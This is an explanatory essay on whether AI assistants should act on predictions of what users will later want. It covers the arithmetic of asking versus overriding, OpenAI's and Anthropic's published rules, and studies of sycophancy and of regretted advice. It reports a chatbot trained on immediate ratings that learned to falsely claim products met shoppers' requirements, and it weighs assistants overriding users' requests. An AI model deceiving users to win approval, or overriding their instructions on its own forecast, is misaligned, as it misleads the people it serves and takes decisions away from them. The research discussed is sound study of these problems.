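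An assistant can catch most changes in preferences and still have well under 80% of its alarms turn out to be right. Suppose it monitors 1,000 preferences and 17.5% of them change, a rate borrowed from the 13-week study of planned events. If it catches 80% of the changes and wrongly flags 10% of the unchanged preferences, it will raise 140 correct alarms (80% of 175) and about 83 false ones (10% of 825), so only 63% of its alarms will be right. There are many false alarms because most preferences haven't changed. To reach 80%, the assistant would have to cut its rate of false flags from 10% to about 4%. If only 8% of preferences changed and the rate of false flags stayed at 10%, 41% of its alarms would be right.

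The next table shows what each response to an alarm would be worth on average if we subtract 0.1 for the user's time and annoyance when she is asked a question, 0.5 for a mistake she undoes, and 4 for a mistake she doesn't undo.

| Response to an alarm | Average value |
|---|---|
| Follow the current request | 0 |
| Ask, if she always answers correctly | 0.53 |
| Ask, if she answers correctly 80% of the time | 0.11 |
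| Act reversibly, if she undoes every mistake | 0.44 |
| Act reversibly, if she undoes half of the mistakes | −0.21 |
| Override the request | −0.85 |

This assistant should ask the user before acting. Overriding her would do harm on average, even though most of the alarms are right. People often mispredict what they will want, but asking is still worthwhile even if she is wrong one time in five. Making a change she can undo is nearly as good as asking if she catches every error, but it becomes harmful if she misses more than about a third of them. A setting that an app changes quietly, with an undo button three menus down, may therefore be no safer than a permanent change.

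The 63% is an average, and the assistant might be 95% sure of some alarms and 40% sure of others. It could then act on the alarms it was surest of and ask about the others, provided its stated confidence was accurate. That assumption is doubtful, since GPT-4o was overconfident when it forecast American attitudes. The example also assumes a more accurate detector than current ones, given that the simulation of consumer confidence could barely predict which individuals would change.

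### Irreversible choices and shared mistakes

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes the example of an assistant that deletes all of a user's files when asked to "clean up my desktop". If the assistant had moved the files into a folder instead, the misunderstanding would have annoyed the user for a minute. If an unwanted permanent deletion does 19 times as much harm as a tidy desktop does good, the assistant would need to be more than 95% sure that the user wanted the files deleted.

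Developers would also have trouble showing that a model deserved so much confidence. To show at the usual 95% level that more than 95% of its forecasts are right, they would need about 59 correct forecasts in a row, or a larger sample if any were wrong. That is easy to collect for desktop files, but each forecast about a residency takes three years to check, and by then the developers will have replaced the model. The formula also leaves out the value of waiting. If the student can still withdraw next week, the assistant gains little by deciding tonight, when it could learn more by seeing how she feels tomorrow.

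Having more users doesn't by itself raise the threshold, because the benefits grow along with the harms. But users of the same model share its mistakes. Suppose an assistant overrides a million people, each time with a stated confidence of 85%. If that figure is accurate, the average gain is 0.25 per person, with the same B and C as before. If the model is overconfident and is right only 70% of the time, the average loss is 0.5 per person, and a single flaw has harmed a large group at once. A million human advisers would also make mistakes, but different ones, so people could notice errors by comparing the advice they got. If everyone asks the same model, errors are harder to notice because a second opinion may repeat them.

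Some harms appear only when an AI treats many people the same way. An assistant might be right that a particular student would be happier outside surgery, but if it steered thousands of students away on the same grounds, hospitals could run short of surgeons, which no calculation about a single student would include. A developer should therefore demand a wider margin above the threshold for acting when a system is widely used than when it advises one person, and should try a new kind of intervention on a few people before offering it to everyone.

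### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's current rules are closest to the designs in which an AI asks and advises. In October 2026, the company issued a new version of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest signal of what that is.

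The new version also directly addresses predicted preferences, in a passage that *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes. OpenAI's example is a user who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. OpenAI says a model that simply sends it has failed to use its abilities where they matter most, but a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. When GPT expects that someone might not endorse a request on reflection, OpenAI wants it to check with them. It should raise the possible regret and help the user think, without treating its prediction as a decision the user has already made. Mowshowitz interprets this to mean that the model should warn people when they are being foolish, then let them go ahead.

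OpenAI also limits what the model may infer from a user's behavior. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports new guidance on using past conversations and memories as evidence of people's intentions and preferences. Users can ask for a one-sided answer, but the model shouldn't assume they want one just because it predicts they would like to hear it. This rules out predicting what will please someone and treating that as their preference.

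Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email is fairly easy, because the user loses little by waiting an hour. The student's case would be harder if she had heard the warning, repeated her request, and had ten minutes left before the deadline. The passage seems to imply that GPT should then withdraw her. OpenAI's models may not behave this way yet, since the company admits that they "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

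Anthropic's constitution, the corresponding document for its Claude models, accepts forms of reliance on AI that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, in which case Claude can supply it. But if she has said that she wants to improve her skills, doing all the work for her would be a disservice. Claude therefore has to estimate what she would endorse on reflection, but the estimate mostly affects how Claude helps, and she can correct it by saying that she just wants the code.

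These rules reflect a worry about power as well as accuracy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues against models deciding which instructions to obey according to a view of what is good for society. The same worry arises with one person. A company could refuse to cancel a customer's subscription because its model predicts that she will miss the service. The company might sincerely believe the prediction, but it also profits from believing it, and she couldn't prove it wrong. If the system were supposed to follow her instructions, she could show that it did something other than what she asked, but she has no such record to appeal to when it acts on its own estimate of her future wants.

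### Help that people later regret

Serving only current preferences is also risky, because other people can exploit a passing impulse. Hunger affects even the snacks people order for a week later, so a grocery service could sell more chocolate by taking next week's orders when customers are hungry. Each order would reflect a genuine current preference, so an assistant that only followed requests would place it.

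Flattery works in a similar way. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal matters for three weeks with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or with none. People normally preferred to take their problems to friends and family. The flattering AI weakened that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral one, a small effect. Feeling understood accounted for more than half of the change, and feeling more certain did not explain it. An assistant trained to please would learn to make people feel understood whether or not its advice was good.

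In *Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of what people do with such advice, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, adopt moral judgments that weren't their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of this kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

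Signs that someone had already acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,600. Typically, a person had sent a love interest, former partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and regretted it immediately. The researchers give examples such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". At that rate, a hundred million conversations a day would include 18,000 such cases. The true rate is probably higher, since many people who regret a message won't tell the chatbot.

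Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs up more often than average. Approval was well below average when people showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average when they had apparently come to believe something false, presumably because they hadn't noticed. Low ratings can therefore reveal harm that users have recognized, but users may rate harmful conversations highly until they recognize the harm.

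These results don't show the same people approving at first and regretting it later, because the researchers saw each conversation separately. People who choose to leave a rating may also differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the approval could reflect a lasting wish to let someone else decide, which a person might endorse on reflection. They also think that in an acute crisis, immediate safety should come before supporting a person's independence.

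Ordinary training doesn't seem to remove the problem. Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, which scores answers by how likely people are to prefer them. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgment, generated 32 answers to each, and had a preference model pick the best. Developers had trained that model to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, but the answers it picked took over the user's judgment about as often as answers picked at random.

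### Training on simulated hindsight

One response is to keep training on people's approval but collect it later, when they know how things turned out. Waiting for real outcomes is slow and can be unethical if the advice is bad. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate the outcomes instead. Their method is a variation on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot to produce answers that evaluators rate highly.

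They trained small language models as shopping advisers in these steps:

1. A simulated shopper has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see a table of three products and their features, but the shopper can't.
2. The shopper asks questions, then buys one of the products or nothing.
3. A separate language model, called the world model, simulates what happens next, such as the shopper finding that the television isn't 8K.
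4. An evaluator, also a language model, sees this outcome and decides which of two conversations served the shopper better.
5. The chatbot trains on 10,000 of these comparisons to give advice like the advice the evaluator preferred.

The third step is important because in ordinary RLHF the evaluator has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the shopper and an unsuitable one −1. If the chatbot falsely claims that a set is 8K and leaves her 90% sure of it, she will value the purchase at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the lie earns a good rating. With hindsight, the purchase is worth −1. The world model's simulation can exclude the conversation, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising her expectations.

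When the researchers trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, simulated shoppers became steadily more satisfied while the real value of their purchases fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to falsely claim that products met requirements. When the researchers trained it with simulated hindsight, satisfaction and real value rose together.

The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, questioned a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return what they had bought. A purchase had a value of −1 if the product didn't meet the requirement. Otherwise, its value was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable product was available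 for $400 had a value of 0.8. Buying nothing had a value of 0.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Average value | Regret rate (returned the product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People liked both chatbots equally well before they knew the outcome. Those who used the one trained on immediate ratings would have done better on average to buy nothing, and their first ratings had no detectable relationship with how well they did. This is much more direct evidence than the thumbs-up data, because the same people gave both ratings. Training on hindsight also helped outside shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, the original model scored 0.44, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.43, and the one trained on hindsight 0.50.

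The participants' wants didn't change during the experiment, however. The researchers assigned each requirement, and hindsight meant learning a fact about a television. The method is therefore good for correcting false expectations, like the student's belief that residents at her first choice get enough sleep. But a simulation of how she will feel about surgery in three years would itself be a preference forecast, and could go wrong in the same ways as any other. If developers waited for real people's hindsight instead, they could reward a chatbot for changing what those people wanted, as Alice's assistant did by soothing her.

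Liang and colleagues point out that errors in the world model don't give the chatbot an incentive to mislead users, since nothing it tells them affects those errors. But the chatbot can still learn the errors. If the world model exaggerated how well doctors adapt to long hours, the chatbot would learn to recommend hospitals with long hours and give the same advice to every student who asked. Each student would still make her own choice, and she could catch the mistake more easily if the chatbot told her what it assumed about the hours, so that she could ask the residents who work them.
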